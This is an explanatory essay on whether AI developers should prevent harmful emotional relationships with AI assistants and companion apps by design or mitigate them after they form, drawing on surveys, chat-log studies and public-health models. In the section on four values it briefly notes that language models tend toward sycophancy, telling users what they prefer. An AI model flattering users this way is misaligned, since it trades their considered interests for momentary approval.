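# Preventing harmful human-AI relationships by design versus mitigating them after they form

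## What the debate is about

Many people now talk to AI systems for company, comfort and personal advice as well as practical help, and some form friendships or romances with them or come to rely on them emotionally. Some of these relationships harm the people in them. The debate is about whether the companies that build these systems should design them so that harmful relationships are less likely to form, or concentrate on limiting the harm once a relationship exists.

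Both approaches have to handle ordinary cases like the following. A man in his fifties moves for work to a new city where he knows nobody. He asks an AI assistant how to contest a heating bill. The answer is good, so he goes back with questions about his lease, then a rash, then whether to call the brother he has not spoken to in two years. Four months later, although he wasn't looking for a companion and the company didn't set out to sell him one, he talks to the assistant every night before he sleeps and tells it things he tells no one else.

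A developer that favours prevention by design would have acted before his first message. It would have trained the assistant not to claim feelings or a life of its own or tell him that it had missed him, and to mention the other people in his life when conversations became personal. It would have done this for every user, since it cannot know in advance which of the people asking about heating bills is lonely. A developer that relies on mitigation after formation would leave the assistant as warm as users like it and watch for signs of trouble. If the nightly talks began to reduce his sleep or his chances of meeting anyone, the assistant would raise the subject and suggest human help, and the company would give him long notice before changing or withdrawing the model he was used to.

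Prevention may make an assistant less warm toward someone who has nobody else to talk to, while mitigation starts only once that person has a relationship to lose. Developers can do some of each, and much of the debate is about which they should rely on more.

### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

The man in the example used a general-purpose assistant, an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that is built for many tasks. A companion app is built mainly for social, emotional or romantic relationships with an AI character. Replika, launched in 2017, lets users create a character as a friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner. Character.AI lets users write their own characters, often modelled on fictional or real people.

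A companion app sells a relationship, so asking its developer to prevent attachment altogether comes close to asking it to shut down. The practical questions are who may use the app and what the character may do to keep them from leaving. With a general-purpose assistant, the relationship is a by-product of features people want for other reasons, such as patience, a pleasant manner and a memory of earlier conversations. The developer can turn these down, but that also makes the assistant worse for people who only want help with a bill. Someone who downloads a companion app has at least chosen a companion, whereas someone who grows attached to an assistant after asking about a heating bill never made that choice.

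Researchers often study companion apps alone. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of such apps, uses "AI companionship" broadly to include personal advice, emotional support and role-play, and lists ChatGPT among the systems people use for it. It covers only products marketed as companions, which is reasonable for an evaluation but leaves out most of the behaviour. In the sample for *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), 467 American and British adults who talk to AI socially, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion, 19.7% named a dedicated app, and 5.4% named an AI built into a social platform. Participants spent an average of about five and a half hours a week with their companion, though this varied very widely.

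### Why people attach to software

People confided in computers long before computers could hold a real conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that exchanged typed messages with its user. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, swapped the pronouns and fitted what was left into a template, so that a remark about being unhappy came back as a question about being unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase inviting the user to go on. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

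This alarmed Weizenbaum. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he warned that even short contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. It troubled him more that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as the beginning of automated therapy. He argued that people should not give certain kinds of work to computers, however well computers might come to do it, because that work requires one person to understand another.

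Later research suggests that the secretary's reaction was not unusual. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments in which people completed a session with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on that same computer rated it more highly than those who used a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague to the colleague's face. Participants denied doing this. Psychologists use the phrase "computers are social actors" to describe how people automatically apply social habits to machines that give the right cues. Conversation is a strong cue because, for nearly all of human history, only other people could provide it. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine interaction at Syracuse University, told Newsday that chatbots "are giving off social cues".

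People can respond emotionally to an AI even when they know it is a machine. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people who turned to AI when they were isolated and attached real emotional significance to the exchanges, though they were well aware that these were artificial. One American survey respondent wrote that AI does not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does". This is a problem for any remedy that consists mainly of reminding people that they are talking to a machine.

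The depth of these bonds is less certain. "Attachment" here means an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to the AI and is distressed at losing it, and such a bond need not be harmful. Psychologists often use the word more strictly, for a bond like the one between a child and a caregiver. Evidence for attachment in this stricter sense is thin. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that the connections are personally meaningful but found no proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction.

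### How many people do this

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took part in a large trial of how people respond to AI that tries to befriend them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the trial, 33% of the 2,028 participants, a sample matched to the UK census, said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, as the man in the example does.

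According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which breaks down the same survey, 68% of the people who reported any such use did so with general-purpose AI and 5% with a product designed for companionship. Since a third of adults reported such use, less than 2% of all adults had used a companionship product this way.

Newer surveys give figures of a similar size, but they measure different things. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users in the United States use AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes". Rainie and Husser (2026) directed the survey, for which the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 people in May 2026. The 27% includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which 66% of the group had used it for. The survey's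 narrower measures are closer to what the debate is about. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. About 8% of adult internet users considered their chatbot a friend.

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who use language models at least weekly use them for personal and emotional support. They also found that 20.2% of the whole sample had at some time used an AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI. That is more than ten times the share implied by the earlier UK survey, but the lower figure is the safer guide to the use of companion apps. Part of the gap comes from wording, because the earlier survey covered only the past year, while Enock and Margetts asked about any past use, and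 nearly a third of those who said yes had tried a companion only once or twice. The sample probably matters too, because it came from an online panel in which 92.7% had used a language model, against 58% in an Ipsos poll they cite.

Young people report more use, and their answers vary even more depending on the question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys of American teenagers in which 13% had used generative AI for emotional support and 52% regularly used it for companionship. In the largest recent study, the polling company Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who had were lonelier than those who had not. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads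 people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. But about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person, so people without one, who do figure in this debate, must be a minority of companion users.

### The third party in the relationship

Unlike a friendship between two people, a relationship with an AI involves a third party, the developer, which decides how the assistant talks, what it remembers, what it costs and whether it will exist next year. The user can see little of this and has no say in it. If the assistant tells the man in the example that it will always be there for him, only the developer could keep that promise, and the developer hasn't made it.

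The developer also holds the transcripts. In the American survey, 39% of people who used AI for social or emotional purposes had told it things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private. A company that earns money from continued use may also profit from the bond it is best placed to weaken.

Users' attachment to an AI companion is most visible when the companion changes or becomes unavailable. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports research in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the reaction to updates that disrupt an AI's perceived identity as separation distress. Temporary outages can also cause distress. When Character.AI went down, AISI researchers following a Reddit community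 devoted to the service saw posting rise to more than 30 times its usual hourly rate, and many posts described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. Members of such a community are probably among the keenest users, so the episode is weak evidence of how common these reactions are. Most people would take a loss more calmly. When asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of the American group said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

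People who run a downloaded model on their own computer are a partial exception, because they can keep it as it is whatever the developer does next. Everyone else depends on a company's continuing decisions, so advocates of both approaches address their demands to developers first.

### How the debate developed

The idea that designers have duties here predates current technology. In 2010 a group of experts convened by two British research funders drew up the UK Principles of Robotics, five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. Under the fourth, robots are manufactured artefacts that should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent. The group had robot pets in mind. It accepted that these could give comfort and even a form of companionship to people unable to care for an animal, but worried that once an owner had become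 attached, a manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs and charge the owner to meet them. The principle therefore covers deception and exploitation but not attachment itself, a distinction debated again in many later proposals for prevention.

Language models moved the question from toys to everyday software. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), a team led from Google DeepMind, asked in *The Code That Binds Us* what makes a relationship between a user and an advanced assistant appropriate, and treated developers' design choices as part of the answer. The UK trial of 2025 then provided experimental evidence that those choices affect how attached people become. New York (from November 2025) and California (from January 2026) required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ofcom,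 Britain's communications regulator, opened its own discussion in November 2026 with *Artificial Intimacy*, a collection of research on AI companions and online safety.

Companies were meanwhile ending relationships that already existed. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model to which many users had become attached, from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Character.AI decision shows how hard it is to separate prevention from mitigation in practice. The ban kept teenagers who had not yet signed up from forming relationships through open-ended chat, but it also ended existing ones, causing the kind of loss that mitigation is supposed to soften.

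## When a relationship with an AI is harmful

To prevent or mitigate harmful relationships, developers need a way to tell which ones are harmful. Someone who talks to an AI assistant every night may be better or worse off for it, and hours of use alone do not show which. Relationships can also be harmful in several ways, which call for different remedies.

### Attachment, dependence, exploitation and displacement

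Attachment is the mildest of the conditions that worry people. Manzini and colleagues compare its unproblematic forms to a child's attachment to a toy. Someone can look forward to talking to a companion app, feel sad for a week when the company closes it, and then get on with life. Emotional dependence is attachment so strong that the person finds parting very hard and chooses less freely.

Material dependence means relying on an AI for practical needs, so that losing it would be disruptive. It does not require affection. A shopkeeper who has let an assistant run his accounts for three years, and no longer knows how they work, is materially dependent on it even if he finds its manner irritating.

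Exploitation means taking advantage of a person's bond or need to get something they would not otherwise give, such as money, private information or more of their time. Dependence can exist without exploitation. Manzini and colleagues point out that people perceive human qualities in machines largely involuntarily. A user can therefore become dependent even if nobody intended it. Exploitation can also happen before a bond forms. An app that offers a lonely new user affection for a monthly fee on his first evening is already taking advantage of his need.

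Displacement occurs when time with an AI replaces human relationships that the person would otherwise have had or kept up. If a woman who used to call her sister for advice about her children now asks an assistant, the sisters may drift apart even if she feels nothing for the assistant. Displacement is hard to establish because it depends on what someone would have done otherwise. If a man talks to an AI on evenings he would have spent watching television alone, the AI has not replaced a human relationship.

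A less affectionate assistant might weaken attachment, but it would do nothing for the shopkeeper, and it probably wouldn't get the sisters talking again.

### Four values and a minimal standard

To judge when a relationship with an assistant is inappropriate, Manzini and colleagues start from four values that various ethical traditions apply to relationships between people. They match each value to a risk.

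| Value | What it asks of a relationship | Matching risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | It does the person some good, and its burdens do not consistently outweigh that good | Direct emotional or physical harm | A user follows bad medical advice because the assistant feels like a trusted friend |
| Flourishing | It leaves room for the person to grow | Limits on personal development | An assistant always agrees, so the user never questions his own view |
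| Autonomy | The person acts on motives of their own | Exploitation of emotional dependence | A persona built to increase engagement draws out more private data |
| Care | The stronger party commits to meeting the other's needs | Material dependence without that commitment | A developer withdraws a service that a disabled user needs every day |

The paper separates flourishing from benefit because a relationship can be pleasant now and bad for someone over the years. Language models tend towards sycophancy, giving users the answers they prefer. Developers also often train them on people's ratings, which capture what someone likes at the moment and are a poor guide to what that person would want on reflection. One Replika user quoted in the paper was glad that a robot has no family, children or friends to deal with. People who get used to this may come to expect the same of each other.

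To assess autonomy, Manzini and colleagues use the medical test of valid consent, which requires that a person be capable of deciding, choose voluntarily and know the relevant facts. Someone who cannot bear to lose an assistant is easy to pressure, so dependence puts voluntary choice at risk. People also pressure each other, but a manipulative friend risks the other person's anger or loss of respect, and that risk does not restrain an assistant. The duty of care falls on the developer, which can change or end the service with little harm to itself.

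The standard is deliberately minimal. By "appropriate", Manzini and colleagues mean only "not inappropriate", and they leave each person to decide what kind of relationship with an AI, if any, is worth having. This suits a company with a very large number of users, because it can rule out exploitation without deciding whether anyone should love a chatbot. But the standard fits flourishing less well than it fits some of the other four values. Few people would call a human friendship inappropriate merely because neither friend challenges the other. Manzini and colleagues accept that users need not want self-improvement from an assistant, and they ask developers to support growth only for those who want it. Flourishing is therefore closer to an option developers should offer than to a limit on what they may do.

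The standard also focuses on the user. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that a relationship could be good for the user and still be wrong, for instance if he neglected relatives who depended on him.

### Whether the comparison with human relationships holds

The framework applies values from relationships between people to relationships with software, and Manzini and colleagues have doubts about this themselves. An assistant can imitate caring for someone, but it cannot care if caring involves feeling concern. They also assume that it has no experiences, so it cannot benefit or flourish in return. Some users may choose an AI because it isn't human and they want something different from it. The four values come from Western philosophy and may represent other cultures' views poorly. Manzini and colleagues defend the comparison as a useful starting point and argue that some of the risks arise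 where the two kinds of relationship differ.

The defence works better for three of the values than for the fourth, flourishing. We can look at the user's life to judge whether a relationship does him more harm than good and whether he is free to leave it, without deciding what the AI is. Care concerns how a company treats its customers, which is already a relationship between people. Flourishing depends most on the comparison with human relationships. People don't complain that a diary never argues back, because they don't expect it to act as a friend. Similarly, the objection to an agreeable assistant has force only if the assistant displaces a friend.

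Some philosophers go further and argue that friendship with a machine can be valuable, or even genuine. They usually begin with Aristotle's three kinds of friend. *Are friends electric?*, an article on human-robot relationships, explains that a utility friend helps you get something, a pleasure friend is enjoyable company, and virtue friends wish each other well out of mutual admiration and shared values. Few people dispute that a machine can be useful or pleasant. Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argued that a robot could be a virtue friend as well. He reasoned that we can judge human friends only by their consistent behaviour. They say and do things that suggest they share our interests and values, and rarely do anything that suggests an ulterior motive. He thought the same evidence should be enough for robots. In case that argument failed, he also made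 the weaker claim that robots can fill other roles in a person's life and complement human friendships.

Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, shared Danaher's sympathies but thought his conditions were too easy to satisfy. Her phone's voice assistant would talk about dinosaurs for as long as she liked without sounding bored, but this did not show that it was interested in dinosaurs or was her friend. She proposed that friendship comes in degrees. Every friendship requires mutual good will, and it is stronger the more optional conditions it meets, such as empathy, shared activities and equality. A colleague you like and drink with after work is a weak friend, while an old friend who meets most of the conditions is a strong one. She thought social robots such as Pepper, which could manage only a narrow range of conversation, could already be weak friends. Current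 assistants can discuss almost anything and often remember what a user told them months ago, so they would meet more of the optional conditions.

The required condition, good will, is the difficult one. Good will normally means wanting things to go well for someone, and critics question whether an AI wants anything. If it means only having no wish to do harm, any inanimate object has it. *Human-AI friendship* concludes that real friendships with AI are possible now. It treats the feelings we associate with friendship as a stand-in for what matters, which is positive intentions on both sides and mostly rewarding interactions. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, concludes that existing robots cannot satisfy the conditions of mutual love and mutual recognition, and that some relationships with them are quasi-friendships, which look like friendship but are not.

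Danaher's weaker claim is enough for judging harm. If a machine can be pleasant, useful company that adds to someone's human friendships, then a relationship with one can be good for that person whether or not it counts as friendship. Proving that an assistant could be a true friend would not show that the relationship is safe, because people harm their friends, and because an assistant, unlike a human friend, has an owner who can change its personality overnight.

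### Looking for harm in real conversations

How often these relationships go wrong is an empirical question. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for research. After removing transcripts that were only role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people.

They studied emotional overreliance, meaning reliance on an AI for emotional support that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces the person's autonomy. This is close to emotional dependence as defined above. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that a reader can spot in a user's messages, such as treating the AI as a genuine companion, confiding private matters, letting it judge one's feelings, or no longer needing to talk to other people. They separately listed 35 harms, ranging from sadness and lost confidence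 to isolation and divorce. Three to five coders read each transcript and recorded a harm only if the conversation tied it to the AI, so they did not count a man as harmed just because he told his chatbot that his wife had been unfaithful.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but harm appeared in only 10.5%, or 12 transcripts. The most common behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 transcripts. At least 46 of those therefore showed no harm, which is good evidence against using companionship itself as the warning sign. Heavy reliance was also concentrated in a few transcripts, with five containing about 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

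Negative emotions and dependency were the most frequent harms, and both occurred with all five of the most common behaviours. Users who treated the AI as a companion were often upset when it failed to give them the attention or understanding they expected. Dependency occurred most often with seeking emotional support from the AI and trusting its personal advice. In two instances, users who let the AI interpret their feelings also became less confident in their own judgement.

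Some of these pairings mean less than they seem to, because the lists of behaviours and harms overlap. Relying on the AI for emotional support is listed as a behaviour, but it is also part of how the researchers define dependency, which is listed as a harm, so coders could record much the same thing twice. The harms also varied greatly in severity. One of the 12 transcripts was a brief chat in which a clash of humour caused tension and the user turned down the chatbot's offer of friendship. In another, a chatbot gave the advice a cautious designer would want, encouraging a woman to see a therapist, and she replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

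The transcripts were also short. For half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates, they covered no more than a few hours. Dependence and displacement develop over months, and much of the evidence for them lies outside the chat. So it isn't surprising that the coders found only five messages in which users had less need to talk to others, and only one in which a user kept returning despite wanting to stop.

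Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the 14 behaviours. At least one set-up met the researchers' standard for 12 of them. The models missed every example of the other two: no longer needing other people, and returning despite attempts to stop. These two are the closest to displacement and to loss of control. They were also the rarest, so there were very few examples to test the models on.

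Even the successful detectors would do worse in use. In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour in question, but in the full set of transcripts, users relied on the AI for emotional support in only 178 of 12,726 messages. The best detector for that behaviour caught about 78% of the examples and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other messages. At those rates, it would produce roughly 140 correct flags and more than 600 false ones across the full set. The estimate of false flags is probably too high, because half of the comparison messages in the tests showed other kinds of overreliance that are easy to confuse with this one. But it still supports the researchers' advice to respond to patterns that recur and build up, and not to let any automatic flag trigger a drastic step by itself.

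### Signs of addiction on Reddit

For a much larger study, *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They used a language model to pick out 8,207 described interactions between a person and an AI companion, and to assign the AI in each one a role. Friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were by far the most common of the ten roles, followed by coach (13%). The others included guardian, therapist and soulmate.

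The model also checked for six signs of addiction, adapted from a framework by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. In his framework, an addictive activity dominates a person's thinking, alters their mood, takes up increasing time, causes distress when they stop, conflicts with the rest of their life and draws them back after they try to quit. The first two signs were associated with romantic roles. The AI dominated the person's thinking or habits in 32% of interactions with soulmates and 29% of those with romantic partners, and it altered mood in 38% of the latter. Disruption of daily life, however, was most frequent with coaches (25%), ahead of guardians (19%) and friends (17%). If this finding holds up, rules that target romantic characters would miss much of the disruption, including some that involves general-purpose assistants people use for advice.

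These signs are loosely defined, however. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate two signs of addiction with a person who wrote that they had sent their AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and were now blushing and distracted at work. Most things people enjoy alter their mood. The researchers also relabelled the sign for escalating use as "attachment to chatbot", although a person can be attached without using a chatbot more and more. In a sample of 40 interactions, the model's judgements about addiction matched those of human annotators 80% of the time.

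Like the posts about the Character.AI outage, these accounts cannot show how common such experiences are, and contented users may never post. About 62% of the posts came from a single community devoted to Replika. From the Character.AI community, the researchers took only popular posts, which favours striking stories. The percentages describe interactions, so the figure for coaches does not mean that a quarter of people with an AI coach have had their lives disrupted. The posts also cannot show whether the AI caused the disruption, since someone whose work and marriage are already in trouble has good reason to look for a coach. Trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots are better suited to answering that question.

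### Three hard cases

A hypothetical widower of 78 talks to an AI every evening about his day and his late wife. He is content, sleeps well and still sees his daughter on Sundays. He is certainly attached to the AI. He treats it as a companion, confides in it and feels less alone, which are three of the 14 behaviours on Nguyen and colleagues' list, so a crude detector would flag him every night. But on these facts, he could stop if he chose, the AI has not replaced anyone in his life, and nobody is taking advantage of him. The relationship meets the minimal standard, provided the developer has some plan for him if it ends the service.

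Different facts would change the answer even if he stayed just as happy. It would be displacement if he stopped taking his daughter's calls, and exploitation if the app raised its price whenever he seemed most attached. His contentment is good evidence that he benefits, but weak evidence about whether he is being exploited or the AI is displacing other relationships. People will still disagree about whether he is flourishing, because nobody can know whether he would have made friends at a bereavement group without the AI. Whether anyone may interfere for his own good is a separate question about paternalism.

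Suppose a 24-year-old student has deleted her companion app four times and reinstalled it within days each time. She enjoys the conversations but wishes she didn't have them. This is emotional dependence, and it is harmful even if every conversation is kind and nobody designed the app to trap her. The consent test misses her case because Manzini and colleagues use "voluntary" narrowly, to mean free from control by other people, and nobody is controlling her. Their broader idea of autonomy, acting on motives that are one's own, fits her case better, since the motive she endorses is her wish to quit. Her failed attempts to quit are much stronger evidence of dependence than her hours of use or a vague feeling that she ought to cut down, which many people have about their phones. Repeated deletions can also leave traces in account records, so the company may be able to see a pattern that someone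 reading her conversations would miss.

Finally, a blind man uses an assistant to get around his city. He feels no affection for it but is materially dependent on it. While the service works, this does him no harm and lets him go where he likes without waiting for help. The danger is that he may give up other support in the meantime. In a similar example from Manzini and colleagues, a visually impaired person decides not to register for a healthcare programme that helps with navigation, because the assistant already does the job, assuming it will continue to. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, that person has neither. This can happen without any of the 14 behaviours appearing in the man's conversations, and making the assistant less warm would not protect him. His safety depends on how long the company intends to keep the service running and how much warning it will give before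 ending it, which raises the question of what the company owes him.

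## The difference between preventing and mitigating

The company could protect the blind man by publishing, on the day it launches the assistant, a plan for what happens if it ever shuts the service down. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) recommends this to companies that make AI companions. The plan would be mitigation in its effect, because it would soften the loss without stopping him from becoming dependent. But it would resemble prevention in its timing, because the company would publish it before he relies on the assistant. Calling a measure "prevention" or "mitigation" therefore leaves unclear whether the word describes when the company acts or what the measure does.

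### When a measure acts, on what, and to what end

Measures differ in when they act, what they act on and what they target. They can act before a bond exists or after it forms. They can act on the product (the model, its features and who may open an account), the conversation (what the assistant says in a particular exchange) or the person (what they know and what help they get). They can target the bond itself, the harm it does while it lasts or the harm of its ending.

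People usually think of prevention as changing the product early to keep a bond from forming, and of mitigation as stepping in later, in the conversation or with the person, to reduce the harm. Many measures fit this division, but the shutdown plan doesn't, because it is built into the product early and yet is meant to reduce the harm caused when the relationship ends.

It is hard to say when a bond with an AI begins. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that reliance on AI for emotional support can build up gradually through routine use. The paper therefore recommends that regulators look at the whole course of someone's use, and proposes requiring an assistant to tell the user when it detects a shift from practical to emotional support. The man with the heating bill might have received this notice in the second month, when a bond was perhaps half formed.

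Disagreement about aims has more to do with values. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app* (2025), the problem lies in the risks that attachment brings. Someone who accepts this will try to reduce those risks and leave the bond alone where possible, while someone who expects most such bonds to end badly will target the bond itself.

### Three levels of prevention

Public health distinguishes three kinds of prevention by the stage at which they act. Primary prevention stops a disorder from developing, as a vaccine does. Secondary prevention finds and treats disease early, often before there are symptoms, and Merck Manuals' *Three Levels of Prevention* gives mammography as an example. Zeitler and Pinhas-Hamiel, writing about diabetes in young people, define tertiary prevention as trying to prevent and control complications once someone has the disease. Usage varies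 a little, and StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes secondary prevention mainly as keeping heart patients from having another heart attack.

If we treat a harmful relationship like a disease, primary prevention means keeping one from developing. Secondary prevention means finding people whose relationship has begun to harm them, before the harm is serious. Tertiary prevention means limiting the damage from a well-established harmful relationship, or from losing it. Prevention by design is mostly primary, and mitigation after formation covers most of the other two levels.

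Attachment is better described as a risk factor than as a disease, because most of the users who treated an AI as a companion in Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts showed no harm. If attachment itself were the disease, these definitions would change, and any message to the contented widower would be treatment. Zeitler and Pinhas-Hamiel call stopping risk factors from developing "primordial prevention" and reserve "primary" for preventing disease in people who already have risk factors. By that stricter usage, training an assistant not to seem fond of anyone is primordial prevention, while helping an attached person stay free to leave is primary. Writers on AI rarely separate the two, although a developer could do the second without the first.

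### Where the comparisons with gambling and drugs hold

Gambling resembles AI companionship in several ways. *Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention* (Price, Hilbrecht and Billi, 2021) describes gambling as having social and cultural value but causing serious problems for an estimated 0.1% to 5.8% of adults, depending on the country, and milder harm for others. Gambling researchers long concentrated on treating the worst cases, and have only gradually turned to the design of games and the conduct of companies. A 2004 British report reviewed in the paper sorted the causes of gambling problems into the agent (exposure to gambling), the host (the gambler's characteristics and experiences) and the environment. The agent and host correspond roughly to the product and the person. The environment includes things developers cannot change, such as whether a man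 in a new city has anyone to have dinner with.

The comparison with a slot machine fails because an assistant can talk with users about the problem, for example by asking whether they have called a brother. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* proposes using such systems for prevention, both for the general public and for people with early symptoms. The product that creates the risk may therefore also provide the remedy, and a developer that removes the product to eliminate the risk would lose that remedy too.

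Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, prefers the comparison with drugs and medical devices. She wants companies to prove that companion bots are safe before selling them, and regulators to have the power to recall those already on the market. In her view, so-called bans on companion bots for children are really recalls, because they remove a product only until the manufacturer makes it safe. She expects regulators to use mandatory recall rarely, but companies would test more carefully knowing that it existed. Weiner (2026), in *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, hopes that large civil penalties will have a similar effect. A company pays a penalty after a child has been injured, but the prospect of paying may change what it builds for other children.

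Drug regulation is a less suitable model once people are attached to an AI companion. Unlike a car recalled for better brakes, a recalled companion may seem like a stranger when it returns, and its user loses its company in the meantime. A single approval would also soon be out of date, because a developer can change an assistant's manner overnight, whereas a drug stays as the regulator approved it. The medical idea of quaternary prevention, which StatPearls describes as protecting patients from unnecessary or excessive treatment, does apply here, since a warning can humiliate a contented user and a ban can cut off a lonely one.

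Other writers use medical language more loosely. The Bennett School (2025) objects that Britain's Online Safety Act "treats symptoms rather than the disease" because it regulates what chatbots say like any other content. The complaint is fair, since the law doesn't address the relationship between user and chatbot, but it leaves unclear whether the disease is the relationship itself or something it leads to.

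### Sorting the measures

The table sorts eleven measures, leaving aside how well they work.

| Measure | When it acts | What it acts on | What it aims at | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an assistant not to claim feelings | From the first message | Product | The bond | Primary |
| Barring under-18s from a companion app | Before a bond, for those who have not joined | Product | The bond | Primary |
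| School lessons about AI companions | Mostly before | Person | The bond and the harm it does | Primary |
| Limit on what the AI remembers | Before or after | Product | The bond | Primary, for new users |
| Notice that talk has turned from tasks to feelings | While a bond may be forming | Conversation | The bond | Primary or secondary |
| Break reminder | Before or after | Conversation | Harm the bond does | Primary or secondary |
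| Classifier that spots growing dependence | Usually after | Conversation | Harm the bond does | Secondary |
| Suggesting human help to a user in trouble | After | Conversation | Harm the bond does | Secondary or tertiary |
| Long notice before withdrawing a model | After | Product | Harm of the ending | Tertiary |
| Counselling for people who have lost a companion | After | Person | Harm of the ending | Tertiary |
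| Ending planned from the first day | Before | Product | The bond and the harm of its ending | Primary and tertiary |

Mental health services also sort prevention by who receives it. Universal measures go to everyone, selective ones to groups at higher risk, and indicated ones to individuals with early signs of trouble. Training an assistant not to claim feelings is universal, an age limit is selective, and a message sent when a classifier detects signs of trouble is indicated. The difference matters for fairness because a universal measure changes the product for many people who were never at risk.

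A break reminder is hard to classify as prevention or mitigation because its timer measures the length of a session and takes no account of the relationship. Manzini and colleagues suggest pop-up notices for adults after long use, and stricter limits that parents could set for children. A reminder might interrupt a new user's first long evening before such evenings become a habit, but for the student who keeps reinstalling her app, it interrupts a habit she already has. In both cases it is meant to protect sleep and time with other people, so its aim is a better basis for classifying it than its timing.

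The effect of a memory limit depends on when the developer introduces it. Bernstein lists lasting memory among the features that make companion bots seem human. If an assistant has never kept anything between conversations, a new user doesn't come to feel that it knows him, though he has to repeat details such as the terms of his lease each time. If the company imposes the same limit two years later, the companion loses details he has already shared, such as his brother's name. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) count wiping a conversation history as a form of discontinuation, alongside shutting down a service. A company could avoid erasing what the AI has already stored by limiting only what it stores from then on.

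A classifier that looks for growing dependence resembles medical screening, but some designs act earlier. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a second AI that checks each message and reply in the context of the whole conversation, and deals with cues that encourage a one-sided bond before the reply reaches the user. Removing a declaration of love from a first conversation would be primary prevention. A company could also use similar software to find people who have relied on an AI for months, which would be secondary prevention and would help them only once the company had decided how to respond.

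Designers can plan a companion's ending from the first day to make the later parting easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mocked up a cloud-shaped companion with few human features and a built-in life cycle, so that the user would know from the start that it would leave. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could grow more independent over time and leave for a happy reason. They point to Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected ones died, but some well-kept ones found a partner and moved away. Knowing about the ending might also keep the user less attached. But a planned ending guarantees a loss that might otherwise never have come, and the 78-year-old widower could reasonably object to another loss.

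### One change, two kinds of user

Suppose a developer makes its model less warm. The model stops saying that it enjoys users' company, and when they describe a bad day, it asks whether they have told anyone else. For someone who signs up the next morning and never knew the warmer version, this is prevention. A woman who already uses the model, but only for her accounts, may not notice the change. But for a man who has talked to it every night for four months, it is as if a friend has turned cool without explanation. By Poonsiriwong and colleagues' definition, he has experienced a discontinuation if the change substantially disrupts his connection to the AI, even though the service never went offline.

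Poonsiriwong and colleagues found this kind of split among people who had been through similar events. They used a language model to search five Reddit communities for posts that might be about endings. It picked out 86,551, and the researchers read about 800 of these closely. People who gave their AI a personal name and wrote about it as a partner tended to describe heartbreak after an update. People who wrote about it as a service tended to complain of a fault, and one called it "annoying". The researchers judged both the bond and the distress from the same posts, so part of the pattern may reflect how expressively people write.

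The developer could apply the change only to new accounts. This would spare attached users the shock but leave them with the version the developer now considers too risky, and they are the people most likely to be dependent on it. Changing the model for everyone would remove the risky version but subject attached users to the shock. This trade-off doesn't arise at launch, because every user is new.

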